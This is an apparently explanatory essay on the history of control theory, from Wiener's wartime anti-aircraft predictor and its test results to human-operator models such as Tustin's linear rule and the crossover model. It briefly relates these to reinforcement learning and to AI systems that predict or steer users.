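# From predicting enemy pilots to predicting users: people as predictable systems in control theory and AI

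## What does it mean to treat a person as a predictable part of a machine?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a system behave as someone wants, such as keeping a room at a set temperature or a ship on its course. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* dates its classical form to the Second World War and the years just after, when the need to aim guns at aircraft drove much of the work. Engineers included both the pilot and the crew on the ground in their calculations, and began to describe them with the mathematics they used for motors and circuits. Related mathematics is now used in artificial intelligence systems that predict, and can also change, what people click on or approve of.

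An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, according to the historian of science Peter Galison in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). A bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covers about 1.4 miles in 20 seconds, so the gunner had to aim at where it would be when the shell arrived. Gunners firing at ships had a milder version of this problem. The US War Department's *Coast Artillery Field Manual, Antiaircraft Artillery* (1940) estimated that they could spend 20 to 40 seconds on measurement and calculation without losing much accuracy. A bomber crossing directly over a battery of three-inch guns at 15,000 feet stayed within range for only two and a half minutes.

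The part of an anti-aircraft system that estimates the aircraft's future position is the predictor. In the standard American equipment of 1940 it worked by drawing a straight line. A mechanical computer measured the aircraft's speed east-west and north-south, multiplied each speed by the shell's time of flight, and added the results to the present position:

future position = present position + velocity × time of flight

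The War Department wrote of the individual pilot that "there is no method by which his actions may be reliably anticipated." It still assumed that he would fly straight, partly because a pilot was about as likely to turn left as right, or to climb as to dive. That argument is weak alone, because a shell aimed midway between a left turn and a right turn misses both. The better argument was that bombers generally had to fly straight near their objective to do their job. The War Department limited the assumption to the time before the pilot noticed that he was under fire.

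Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on a predictor for curved flight between 1940 and 1942, thought the pilot was less free than that. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) pointed out that too sudden a turn would knock the pilot unconscious and might break up the plane, and that the controls take time to change the plane's path. He added that a man under the strain of combat will probably fall back on his training.

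### Feedback, controllers and plants

The gunner needs a forecast because nothing can correct the path of an ordinary shell once it has left the barrel. Most control engineering concerns cases where correction is possible, and it relies on feedback, which means using the difference between a result and a goal to correct the next action. For example, if a household thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the thermostat turns on the heating. The room warms, the difference shrinks, and at 20 degrees the heating goes off. The idea goes back at least to Cornelius Drebbel, who died in 1633. Bissell describes a regulator of his in which a thermometer worked a valve on a furnace flue, with screws for changing the desired temperature.

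In control engineering, the controller is the device that works out the correction, and the plant is the thing it acts on. Here the thermostat is the controller and the heated room is the plant. *Introductory Concepts*, the opening chapter of a textbook on control systems engineering, defines the plant as the part of the system to be controlled and says that a system may be physical, biological or economic, so the definition does not exclude a person.

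Unlike a thermostat, whose setting seldom changes, a servomechanism is a machine that uses feedback to follow a command that keeps changing. In a powered gun mount, the command is the direction in which the gun should point, and a motor turns the gun to reduce the gap between that direction and the actual one. But if the correction is too strong or comes too late, the machine overshoots, corrects in the other direction, and overshoots again. Wiener noted that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing violently in this way.

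### The person as a black box

An engineer can control a boiler without knowing what happens inside it, as long as they know how much heat comes out, and how soon, for a given flow of fuel. Engineers call a system a black box when they describe it only by how its output depends on its input. Galison traces the term to wartime work on radar. In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener used it for apparatus that performs a definite operation on its present and past input, though we may know nothing about the structure that performs it.

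Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, extended the method to anything that behaves. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, and Julian Bigelow was the engineer who worked with Wiener on the predictor. The three defined output as any change an object produces in its surroundings, and input as any outside event that modifies the object. They deliberately left out internal structure. They argued that one kind of analysis could cover the outward behaviour of both people and machines, though they wrote that studying their structure reveals deep differences.

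Treating an enemy pilot as a predictable part of a machine was appealing because nobody on the ground could ask him what he intended or see anything of him except the motion of his aircraft. Galison gives the example of a plane that rocks from left to right every two seconds. The cause might be a flaw in the design, clumsy handling or a regular gust of wind, but which one it is makes no difference for aiming a gun.

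Galison observes that once the analysis had begun in this way, the gunner looked much like the pilot, because he too had a measurable delay between deciding to turn the gun and turning it. An engineer could question the gunner, unlike the enemy pilot, but Wiener's discussion of voluntary movement suggests that the answers would reveal little. A man who picks up a pencil wills the result, but few people could name the muscles that produce it.

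A record of a person's inputs and outputs covers only the conditions under which it was made, and it leaves out the person's reasons. If a pilot flies straight because he has not yet noticed the guns, the record shows only that he flies straight. How much these limits matter depends on what the engineer wants the description for.

### Forecast target, loop component, plant

Gunners treat an enemy pilot as a forecast target when they want to know where he will be and are not trying to change it. Their forecast depends on past patterns persisting. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report on the predictor, Wiener (1942) wrote that the relevant averages have to be much the same from one stretch of data to another, and that whether they are is a question of fact. The German V-1 flying bomb came close to the ideal case because its motion was simple and it had no pilot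 who could decide to change course. *制御技術の歴史* (2021), a Japanese essay on the history of control technology, explains that the V-1 flew low and fast, which made it hard to catch on radar, but moved in a simple way. The Computer History Museum describes the M9, an American device for directing anti-aircraft guns, as especially successful against the V-1.

Accurate anti-aircraft fire can make a pilot abandon the flight pattern that gunners use to predict his position. The government committee that oversaw Wiener's work warned in a foreword to his report that a sufficiently deadly defence against straight flight would force enemy aircraft to stop flying straight. Gunners may therefore change a pilot's behaviour without meaning to, but they are still only predicting it, because they aim at where he will be and gain nothing from his changing course.

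A gunner tracking an aircraft is a loop component, a person who does part of the work inside the control system. He sees the gap between his sight and the target and turns a handwheel to close it, much as a thermostat closes the gap between a room's temperature and the one it is set to. *Anti-aircraft fire control and the development of integrated systems at Sperry, 1925-40* (Mindell, 1995) describes early electrical control systems that used people as well as feedback devices to close their loops, and Bissell notes that a typical anti-aircraft system under manual control could involve up to 14 operators. One job on the American equipment was to keep pointers matched on a dial. The War Department remarked that an operator could do this by hand but that a power drive did it more smoothly. Either the operator or the motor could do this job, and an engineer could describe both by how late and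 how unevenly they responded.

A description of a person as part of a machine holds only while the task stays the same. Bigelow built a test apparatus in which an operator chased a moving spot of light, using a control that falsified the feel of his own movements. Wiener reported that the task was deliberately too hard for the operator to perform accurately, and that this made the resulting tracks statistically stable. The regularity came from the man and the task together. The same is true of driving, which Bekey's *Man-Machine Control Systems* lists among the cases where a person serves as an element in a control system. A model of a driver keeping to a motorway lane might capture the small steering corrections very well, but it would be useless for the same driver looking for a parking space.

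Some engineers were willing to treat the tracking operator as a model of people in general. In 1945 George Philbrick, a member of the wartime fire-control committee, wrote, "People 'track' during every conscious moment" (used as an epigraph in Mindell's *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, 1996). Philbrick seems to have been thinking of the operator at the controls, not the enemy pilot.

A person becomes the plant when the system acts on them to change what they do. Suppose a battery fired to make the bombers turn back before they reached the city, rather than to hit them. The pilot would then have the role of the room in the thermostat's loop, with bursting shells in place of heat. The gunners would need to know how he responds to shells, and he would have to respond reliably. They couldn't learn this from records of undisturbed flight, however complete.

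So a pilot can be easy to forecast and impossible to steer. If he holds his course through anything, a straight-line predictor will forecast his position accurately, but gunfire will not turn him back. Gunners can drive off a pilot who swerves at the first burst, but they will have trouble hitting him. Similarly, a railway company that has seen a commuter catch the 8.05 every working day for a year can forecast with some confidence that she will catch it tomorrow, and still have no idea whether a cheaper ticket would move her to the 9.05.

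### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of AI, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learning system, or agent, is in some state and chooses an action. Its environment then returns a reward and a new state. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that affects what happens next.

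*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates this with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for running out of power. The model represents the office workers only by the average number of cans they bring while the robot waits.

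Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) described every control problem as one of manipulating a system's input so that its behaviour meets some specification. A footnote in the textbook makes the link with control engineering explicit by equating agent, environment and action with the engineers' controller, plant and control signal. The textbook uses the newer words because they mean more to a wider audience. On that usage, any person outside the agent belongs to the plant. It helps to use a stricter definition, in which the plant is only what the controller acts on to get the result it is built to achieve. The office workers are part of the robot's environment, but they don't meet this definition, because nothing the robot does in the model makes them bring more cans. They would meet it if the robot could beep at passers-by and learned that beeping brought in more cans. They would also be harder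 to model, because people remember being beeped at yesterday and the state would have to include that.

### The historical claim

Galison claims that the wartime picture of the enemy pilot, as a self-correcting machine that gunners knew only from outside, became the picture of human beings in cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. "The enemy as human-machine black box becomes us as human-machine black box," he told Najafi. Testing this claim, or any extension of it to present-day AI, depends on what sort of connection the evidence supports. Showing influence requires evidence such as a letter, a citation or a person who carried a method from one project to another. Such evidence links the predictor to the 1943 paper. Wiener recalled that after he and Bigelow came to see feedback as central to voluntary action, they asked Rosenblueth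 whether any illness makes patients overshoot as an over-corrected machine does. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, also traces the paper to the anti-aircraft work. Shared mathematics is weaker evidence, because two groups can take the same equations from a common source or reach them separately. Wiener acknowledged in his 1942 report that the Russian mathematician Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar method of prediction somewhat earlier, and that he himself learned of it only when his own account was well under way. Resemblance is weaker still, because a program that guesses a user's next click would resemble a device that guesses a pilot's next turn even if its programmers had never heard of Wiener.

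## How did Wiener's predictor forecast a pilot, and how well did it work?

Wiener's first attempt at a predictor used no statistics. Masani (1990), in *Bigelow and Anti-Aircraft Fire Control, 1940–1945*, traces it to early November 1940, when Wiener suggested to engineers at MIT that an electrical network might predict an aircraft's future positions from its past ones. He tested the idea on the differential analyzer, a large calculating machine at MIT, with tracks made of straight segments joined at corners. A network that predicted well along a straight segment overshot enormously at the next corner, and the overshoot grew exponentially as he added stages to the circuit. With only a few stages, the network hardly predicted at all. Mindell reports that Wiener thought the difficulty was fundamental and compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

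A predictor therefore had to give up some accuracy in steady flight to avoid wild errors at the turns. The right amount depends on how often and how sharply aircraft turn, which is a statistical question. Wiener and Bigelow spent much of 1941 on a theory that would answer it from records of past flight. The National Defense Research Committee, the government's wartime research body, paid for the work through its fire-control section, headed by the mathematician Warren Weaver. The section became Division 7 at the end of 1942.

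### Hits and squared errors

To find the best compromise, Wiener needed to measure how far a predictor fell short of a perfect one. Gunners cared about the number of hits, but hits come in whole numbers, and the calculus Wiener wanted to use works on quantities that change smoothly. He settled on the mean-square error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome. If three forecasts miss by 10, 10 and 100 yards, the squares are 100, 100 and 10,000, and their average is 3,400, nearly all of it from the 100-yard miss.

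Wiener acknowledged in his December report that the choice of squared error had "serious faults." He argued that a shell that bursts 100 yards from the plane is as wasted as one that bursts a mile away, yet the squared error of the mile miss is about 310 times larger. He also assumed that any burst within 40 yards would destroy the target. A predictor that is always 15 yards out therefore destroys no more aircraft than one that is always 20 yards out, but it gets a much better score. A small change in error matters only if it moves a burst across the 40-yard limit, and squared error gives no special weight to errors near that limit.

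Division 7 added a footnote calling the remark about the mile somewhat too strong. It cited calculations for the British 3.7-inch gun in which, for one assumed spread of bursts, about a fifth of the rounds that did vital damage burst more than 400 feet from the target. This means only that the lethal zone has a less definite edge, so Wiener's complaint still holds. He knew of no manageable way to work with hits directly. He suggested keeping the squared error and cutting out, by hand, the stretches of a flight that had no military importance.

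### How the past becomes a forecast

The method starts with a record of an aircraft's position at each second. One then computes autocorrelations, which measure how strongly a quantity at one moment is related to the same quantity some seconds later. For a lag of five seconds, for example, one multiplies each value by the value five seconds after it and averages the products over the whole record.

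A simplified case shows what can be done with such numbers. Suppose a pilot wanders from side to side of the line he means to fly, and let s(t) be his sideways distance from that line at second t, with an average of zero. Suppose also that the correlation between one second and the next is 0.95, and that it shrinks by the same factor with every further second, so that at h seconds it is 0.95ʰ. The gunner forecasts the distance h seconds ahead by multiplying the present distance by some weight w. As a share of the variance, which here is the average of s(t)², the mean-square error is

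1 − 2w × 0.95ʰ + w²

This is smallest when w equals 0.95ʰ, and the error is then

1 − 0.95²ʰ

The best forecast leaves about 19% of the variance unexplained at two seconds and 87% at 20 seconds. If the plane is now 100 yards to the right of its line, the forecast is 90 yards to the right for two seconds ahead but only 36 yards for 20 seconds ahead, because the present position matters less over a longer wait and the best guess moves closer to the average. If the plane's typical distance from the line is 100 yards, the forecast's typical error is 43 yards at two seconds and 93 yards at 20. A gunner who has to wait 20 seconds would do almost as well by ignoring the wandering and aiming at the line.

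Looking further back doesn't help in this example. Suppose the gunner also uses the distance one second ago, with a weight v. For the squared error to be as small as possible, the errors must have no correlation left with either of the values he uses, since he could exploit any that remained. That condition gives two equations:

w + 0.95v = 0.95ʰ

0.95w + v = 0.95ʰ⁺¹

The solution is w = 0.95ʰ and v = 0, so the older value drops out. In records with longer patterns, such as a slow weave, older values do get a nonzero weight. If each value is unrelated to the one before, the best forecast is the average, which has no skill, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

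Wiener's real calculation used ten weights. He worked with the aircraft's movement from each second to the next, because these movements may keep a steady pattern even as the aircraft's position changes. He treated the two horizontal coordinates separately. He used the autocorrelations to compute a spectrum, which breaks a record down into oscillations of different periods, and found a marked gap at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He attributed the slower oscillations to the aircraft's own motion and the faster ones to mistakes by the people tracking it.

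Write a(m) for the autocorrelation of movements m seconds apart, and a′(m) for the slow part of it, which Wiener attributed to the aircraft. Let w(k) be the weight on the movement k seconds ago. For a forecast 20 seconds ahead, the equations are

w(0)·a(j) + w(1)·a(|j − 1|) + … + w(9)·a(|j − 9|) = a′(j + 1) + a′(j + 2) + … + a′(j + 20)

with one equation for each j from 0 to 9. The left side contains what the past movements have in common with one another. The right side contains what they have in common with the aircraft's movement over the next 20 seconds, which is why it has 20 terms. Once a person has solved for the ten weights, forecasting takes only multiplication and addition. If X(n) is the present position,

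forecast for 20 seconds ahead = X(n) + w(0)·[X(n) − X(n − 1)] + … + w(9)·[X(n − 9) − X(n − 10)]

If all ten weights equal 2, this formula becomes a straight-line rule that doubles the distance covered in the past ten seconds and adds it to the present position. If an aircraft has flown 1,200 yards in ten seconds, the rule predicts that it will fly another 2,400 in the next 20. Fire-control engineers called this kind of rule a memory-point method, because the line runs from a remembered position through the present one. Wiener used it as his main standard of comparison. His equations searched a family of rules that included it, so his weights should give at least as small a mean-square error on the record that supplied the autocorrelations. The mathematics could not show whether they would produce more hits or do as well on a different flight.

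The weights are useful on a new flight only if flight is stationary, meaning its statistical pattern stays the same over time. Zadeh and Ragazzini noted in *An Extension of Wiener's Theory of Prediction* (1950) that Wiener's theory gives the best predictor when the series is stationary and its correlations are known. But they noted that in practice series often aren't stationary.

Wiener started work on prediction about a year after Kolmogorov's first paper, and in *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory* (1950) he explained how their aims had differed. Kolmogorov had asked how small the error of a linear forecast could be for a series measured at separate instants. Wiener wanted a way to reach that minimum error in continuous time, using circuits that could run next to a gun. He set out the general theory in a February 1942 report, nicknamed the "Yellow Peril" for its yellow cover and difficult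 mathematics. Bode and Shannon (1950), in *A Simplified Derivation of Linear Least Square Smoothing and Prediction Theory*, rederived the results from ideas about electric circuits and credited both men, calling it the "Wiener-Kolmogoroff" theory. A closely related technique, which estimates a signal from noisy measurements, is named after Wiener alone, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wiener Filtering* teaches it as the linear method with the smallest mean-square error.

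### Bigelow's moving lights

Wiener and Bigelow had no flight records for the first trials, so they used tracks from Bigelow's light-chasing apparatus. Clockwork moved a guide light across a wall, and the operator steered a second light after it. His control set the second light's speed instead of its position, so he had to start correcting before the light reached the place where he wanted it to stop.

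The apparatus measured the gap between the two lights as a voltage and sent it to two chart recorders, one directly and the other through a prediction circuit. Wiener and Bigelow had worked out the circuit's settings from the autocorrelations of earlier runs. If the circuit worked, its trace would show changes in the gap before the other trace did. Wiener reported "a very significant degree of prediction", but he gave no figure for it and did not say how many seconds ahead the circuit predicted. Bigelow also showed that he could build the circuits from amplifiers, resistors and capacitors, without the coils that usually caused designers the most trouble.

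On 1 July 1942 Weaver came to see the predictor with three colleagues from the fire-control section. One of them, George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, operated it and, according to Mindell, recalled "the feeling of having my mind read." Weaver wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle."

Weaver had reason to wonder, because the demonstration was weak evidence that the predictor would work on bombers. The guide light followed clockwork, and Bigelow had designed the operator's task to produce steady statistics, but no one had designed a bomber crew's task that way. How far ahead the device had to predict matters even more, because a visitor could reasonably feel that the machine had read his mind even if the same mathematics was useless for aiming a heavy gun. Galison told Najafi that the device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead and that even ten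 seconds was too far. In the example above, a predictor that accounts for 81% of the variance at two seconds accounts for only 13% at 20.

The section then decided it needed to know how real aircraft flew and how real crews tracked them. Wiener and Bigelow toured military establishments around the country, apparently without an itinerary or authorisation. Weaver's office was soon receiving telegrams about the pair, and he suggested filing the matter under "innocents abroad." Mindell places the light experiment after this trip, but according to Wiener's own report it was running by early summer, before they left. They came back with what they needed most, the records of two flights at Camp Davis in North Carolina, which the Army's Anti-Aircraft Board had numbered 303 and 304.

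### Courses 303 and 304

Wiener tested his predictor on paper. For each second of a recorded flight, he compared the forecast with the aircraft's actual position 20 seconds later and counted a hit if the two were within 40 yards. In December he computed his weights from course 303 and tried them first on 303 itself. His forecast had a smaller mean-square error than the ten-second memory point and was closer at 90 of 134 points. But it scored only 43 hits to the memory point's 41, which he thought was scarcely enough to justify building new apparatus.

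Wiener's forecast was closer two-thirds of the time but gained only two hits. His own objection to squared error largely explains this. The worst forecasts came early in course 303, and his method reduced those errors considerably. But cutting a miss from 400 yards to 200 greatly lowers the mean-square error without adding a hit. "A least-square method is dominated by its bad points," he wrote, and he planned to repeat the calculation using the later part of the flight.

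He also insisted that a method had to work on flights other than the one it came from. When he applied the weights from course 303 to course 304, the mean-square error still seemed slightly smaller than the memory point's, but the memory point scored 53 hits to 48 and was closer 57% of the time. Over the two flights combined, the simple memory-point rule was 3% ahead on hits.

In a letter to Weaver in January 1943, Wiener reported a second round of tests, based on a method from Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Bode's predictor took a single memory point in the aircraft's past and extended the line from there through its present position. (Division 7 pointed out that one of its members, Duncan Stewart, had thought of this considerably earlier.) Wiener tried Bode's original method, with the memory point at the start of the run, and a modified version that kept the memory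 point ten seconds behind the aircraft. He also tried using statistics to correct the errors in Bode's forecast across the line of flight. For this combination, he removed the December limit of ten seconds of past data and used the statistics of both flights.

| Wiener's test | Method | Hits on 303 | Hits on 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | Memory point 10 seconds back | 41 | 53 |
| December 1942 | Statistical, weights from 303 | 43 | 48 |
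| January 1943 | Bode, fixed memory point | 6 | 35 |
| January 1943 | Memory point 10 seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| January 1943 | Bode with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

The fixed memory point did badly on course 303 because that flight was visibly curved, and a line from a point far in the past soon aimed the gun at the wrong place. Moving the memory point along with the aircraft corrected most of this error. Adding the statistics to Bode's method also helped a great deal, but no more than moving the memory point did. Over the two flights, the moving memory point scored 77 hits and the statistical method 72. That is a poor result for the statistical method, since Wiener tested it on the same flights that had supplied its statistics. He remarked that it was easy to find statistical methods that slightly improved the score on either flight, but not on both at once. Statisticians now call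 this overfitting, or fitting a rule to the peculiarities of one set of data.

The same ten-second rule scored 41 hits on course 303 in December and 22 in January, and Wiener did not explain why, so methods can safely be compared only within one month's test. Successive seconds of one flight are also far from independent, and a lead of one or two hits means little. The trackers had measured only angles, and Wiener assumed that the aircraft stayed at a constant height, so any climb or dive appeared in the data as false horizontal movement. He said that two flights were too few to design a predictor from and that the work would need tens of flights, probably hundreds.

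Still, Wiener concluded that his methods brought no practical improvement over the memory point, and that neither did substantially better than the equipment the Army already had. Mindell quotes Weaver's diary entry of 10 November, in which Weaver wrote that Bigelow had reached the same view and seriously doubted that Wiener could bring himself to say so. Wiener said so three weeks later. He even wrote that results in the field were already close to "the best obtainable by any imaginable apparatus." A test of a few linear rules on two flights can't support a claim that broad.

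Wiener considered three explanations for the failure: bad tracking, the limit of ten seconds of past data, and the chance that the aircraft would change its flight pattern, deliberately or not, while the shell was in the air. He was convinced that the last mattered most. The January tests gave him some support, since he found that the ten-second memory point would do about as well with six or 20 seconds of past data. He expected his method to show its advantage at much shorter times of flight. But at short range it would have to compete with light automatic guns firing tracer, whose gunners could see where their shots were going and correct their aim.

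Wiener advised the committee that long-range prediction had reached the point of diminishing returns and that it should concentrate on equipment that was quick to produce and simple to use. The project ended that January. It had cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of the wartime spending of the committee's fire-control section.

### Pilots who meant to fly straight

In October 1942, Weaver wrote to Wiener and several Army officers to ask which kinds of curved flight were worth predicting. He distinguished deliberate evasion, wide sweeping changes of direction, the very gentle curve of a pilot trying to fly straight, and the irregular bumps of a straight flight in rough air. Wiener replied in January, ruling out evasion almost entirely. He wrote that an evading pilot's path is "much too curved" to predict usefully over the time a shell takes to reach an aircraft at 10,000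 feet or more. He thought prediction might conceivably be worthwhile for small guns at very short range, but doubted that mathematics could compete there with simple sights and an overwhelming volume of fire. Based on evidence from military sources, he judged wide sweeping turns too rare in combat to justify special equipment.

That left the pilot who was trying to fly straight but not quite managing it. Wiener couldn't fully separate the gentle curves from the bumps, but he found that together they threw the forecasts off enough to prevent a good many hits. His statistics described these small departures from a straight line, which came from the air, the aircraft, the pilot's handling and the trackers' mistakes. The method did not represent any decision by the pilot to outwit the gun.

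Division 7 had warned in its foreword that deadly fire against aircraft flying straight would make pilots stop flying straight, and "this very success would make the problem relatively unimportant." The division gave this as a reason to study curved flight, but Wiener's letter makes the warning more discouraging, because he had judged the kind of evasion that good shooting would provoke impossible to predict. The records could not have shown this change in flying, because they came from a test site in North Carolina and not from pilots under fire. The division still thought the study well worthwhile and expected the general theory to have other uses.

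Later accounts often describe a more ambitious machine. A review of books on cybernetics in the Los Angeles Review of Books says Wiener used the moving lights to model "the evasive maneuvers of a fighter pilot in the heat of battle." But the clockwork light took no evasive action, and the December report concerned heavy guns firing at long range on aircraft in roughly level, straight flight. Mindell also corrects an account by Masani and Ralph Phillips, which credits directors built on such principles with impressive results in the air war of 1942 to 1944. Electrical directors did not enter service until 1944, and one of them, Bell's M9, dates from well before Wiener had a result to offer.

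Galison's account, the basis for his reading of cybernetics, is harder to judge. He told Najafi that the predictor's statistics came from "that particular run, with that pilot, at that time," so the machine learned to behave as one pilot would. The evidence partly supports this. Bigelow set his prediction circuit from earlier runs on the apparatus, and if the same operator made those runs, the circuit was fitted to one person. Mindell also describes a 1941 design that kept comparing an aircraft's path with its earlier predictions. Galison adds that data from one pilot did not predict another well. The result on course 304 also suggests this, though Wiener's papers identify flights, not pilots.

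In the tests of 1942 and 1943, by contrast, Wiener calculated the weights beforehand from complete records and did not change them during a flight. He called the autocorrelations the difficult and expensive part, and a gun battery probably could not have computed new ones in the roughly two and a half minutes that a bomber might stay within range. In 1950, he described the aim as predicting an aircraft from general statistics about how it flies and particular knowledge of its immediate past. On course 304 in December, the general statistics came from a single other flight, and the particular knowledge was the aircraft's last ten seconds of movement.

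## Did gunners and pilots turn out to behave like fixed machine parts?

Wiener could study pilots only through other people's flight records. Engineers who studied crews on their own side could put a man at the controls, change the machine and see how his behavior changed. They wanted figures for the man like those for a motor, which an engineer can measure on a test bench and then use to design any gun mount.

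In 1930 W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan had given a reason to think that no such figures existed. In a report on aeroplane stability for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee, they wrote that a pilot who flew one machine according to certain laws might not apply the same laws to another. He would adapt his flying to the new machine, even without meaning to, and the possible laws were too numerous to analyse. McRuer and Krendel quote this warning in their 1974 review for NATO, *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, and add that the problem is even harder because training, fatigue, motivation and instructions also affect how a pilot flies.

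### Tustin's gun layers

Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at the British firm Metropolitan-Vickers, lectured in 1942 on the firm's methods for designing gun controls, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution*. He spoke to the Servo Panel, a committee through which British engineers exchanged wartime work on servomechanisms. Tustin also studied gun layers, the men who keep a gun pointed at a moving target. In his tests, a handle set the speed at which a powered gun turned, and he compared the handle's movement with the error in aim.

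He hoped that the relation between the error and the gun layer's response would be "approximately linear." A response is linear if doubling the error doubles the response, and the response to two errors together is the sum of the responses to each. Engineers already knew how to calculate whether a servomechanism made of linear parts would be steady. If the gun layer was linear too, they could include his response in the same equations.

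The gun layers were not linear, but Tustin found a linear rule that was close enough to be useful. In this rule, the speed of the handle depended, after a short delay, on the error and how fast the error was changing. The remnant is the difference between what the layer did and what the best linear rule predicts. If the rule predicts that the handle will be at 10 degrees and the layer has it at 11, the remnant at that moment is one degree. Groups at MIT's Radiation Laboratory and at Aberdeen Proving Ground, working independently of Tustin, also treated American gunners as nearly linear. McRuer and Krendel's history of the field starts with Tustin and these groups, not with Wiener's predictor.

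Anyone can split a record into a linear part and a remnant, however erratic the man, so the split is informative only when the remnant is small. How closely a pilot behaved like a linear machine part turned out to depend on his aircraft. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) describes tests by an engineer named Hall, who counted a pilot as linear if the remnant was below 5% of his stick movements. Skilled pilots met this standard in simulated aircraft that responded quickly and settled without much swinging, and they rated these aircraft well. In sluggish aircraft that kept swinging, they fell into a "rather frantic switching" of the stick from one extreme to the other.

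McRuer and Krendel concluded after three decades of measurements that no model would remove most of the remnant, the part of a pilot's response that the model left unexplained, in simple tasks, because it came from random changes in how the pilot responded from moment to moment. Critics of the method had suspected that a better model would explain much of it.

### Craik's intermittent corrections

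Tustin's rule describes a man who responds continuously, but the psychologist Kenneth Craik thought that people respond in bursts. Gaines reports that in 1947 Craik described tracking as a series of "intermittent corrections" consisting of "ballistic movements," which cannot be corrected once they are under way. On this account the operator is an intermittent servo. He sees an error, starts a movement to remove it, and cannot respond to a new error until he starts the next movement. Simpler experiments also suggested that people respond intermittently. Telford had reported in 1931 that when two signals come within about half a second of each other, the response to the first interferes with the response to the second.

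It is hard to decide between the two accounts from the motion of the gun or aircraft, because a heavy machine smooths out the jerks in the operator's hand movements. In one of Gaines's examples, an operator follows a target that swings back and forth every ten seconds. His hand moves in visible steps, but together they roughly form a smooth wave that lags behind the target.

By the 1960s engineers had built working models of Craik's kind. In one by Lange (1965), the operator looks at the error and how fast it is changing about every 150 milliseconds, then drives his hand with full force one way and then the other. The model's output correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with that of highly trained operators. But a person who looked at regular intervals would leave sharp peaks in the spectrum of the remnant, and McRuer and Krendel report that the measured spectra were smooth. Lange had suggested letting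 the interval vary at random, which would blur the peaks, so the smooth spectra rule out an operator who looks at regular intervals but not intermittent control in general.

### The crossover model

Neither account answered Crowley and Skan's objection that whatever rule a pilot followed in one aircraft would not carry over to the next. After the war, the US Navy and Air Force paid for measurements of pilots on many different simulated machines. McRuer, Krendel and others found that the pilot's rule did change from machine to machine, but that the pilot and the machine together behaved in much the same way each time.

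Most of these experiments used a task called compensatory tracking. A screen shows only the error, which is the gap between a target and the machine's output, and the person moves a stick to close it. The target moves in a way that looks random, so the person cannot learn what comes next. For a practised person, the result is approximately

speed of the output now = ω_c × (error τ seconds ago)

Here τ is the total delay and ω_c measures how strongly the pilot and machine together respond to an error. If ω_c is 4 per second and the error was one degree τ seconds ago, the output now moves towards the target at four degrees per second. A device whose output changes at a rate proportional to its input is called an integrator, because the output is a running total of the input. The crossover model therefore treats the pilot and machine together as an integrator with a delay.

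The model takes its name from ω_c, the crossover frequency. If the error swings back and forth at ω radians per second, the pilot and machine together make the output swing ω_c/ω times as much. This ratio, the loop gain, is 1 at ω_c. Suppose ω_c is 4 radians per second, or one full swing (2π radians) every 1.6 seconds. At 0.4 radians per second the gain is 10, so a small error is enough to make the output follow a slow target. At 40 radians per second the gain is 0.1, and the output hardly responds. McRuer and Krendel claim accuracy only near ω_c, the frequency that matters most for whether the loop is stable.

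The pilot has to do something different for each machine. With a position control, the stick sets the output's position, roughly as a car's accelerator pedal sets its speed. With a rate control, it sets how fast the output changes, as a steering wheel does for a car's heading. With an acceleration control, it sets how fast that speed changes, as in turning a spacecraft that has no automatic damping. Engineers write 1/s for integration and s for rate of change, and they multiply these terms when one device feeds another. Leaving out constants and the delay, pilot times machine has to come to 1/s every time:

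| Control | Machine | Pilot | What the pilot does | Delay in one recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 1/s | Adds up the error over time | 0.18 seconds |
| Rate | 1/s | 1 | Responds in proportion to the error | 0.14 seconds |
| Acceleration | 1/s² | s | Responds to how fast the error is changing | 0.43 seconds |

With a position control, the pilot has to do the integrating himself, so he keeps moving the stick as long as any error remains. A rate control integrates once for him. An acceleration control integrates twice, which is once more than he needs. If he kept pushing towards the target until he reached it, he would arrive at full speed and overshoot, so he has to start braking before he gets there.

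McRuer and Krendel estimated these delays by eye, sliding one trace along another until the two matched. The rate and acceleration recordings came from a professional instructor pilot, but the position recording came from a relatively untrained non-pilot, so its delay is not strictly comparable with the others.

In the model, the longer delay with an acceleration control lowers the ω_c at which the loop becomes unstable. Instability begins once ω_c × τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, because the corrections then arrive so late that they make the swings grow. The limit on ω_c is about 11 with a delay of 0.14 seconds, but about 3.7 with a delay of 0.43 seconds. In the acceleration recording, the output swings in a way that the target's movement does not explain.

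The pilot also adjusts how strongly he responds. If an engineer doubles the machine's sensitivity to the stick, the pilot responds roughly half as strongly, so ω_c stays about the same. Crowley and Skan were therefore right that figures from one machine would be wrong for the next, but an engineer who knows the next machine can predict how the pilot will adjust.

The engineer can also estimate how well pilot and machine will track. If the target's movement is spread evenly over frequencies up to ω_t, and ω_t is well below ω_c, the mean-square error is about

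⅓ × (ω_t/ω_c)²

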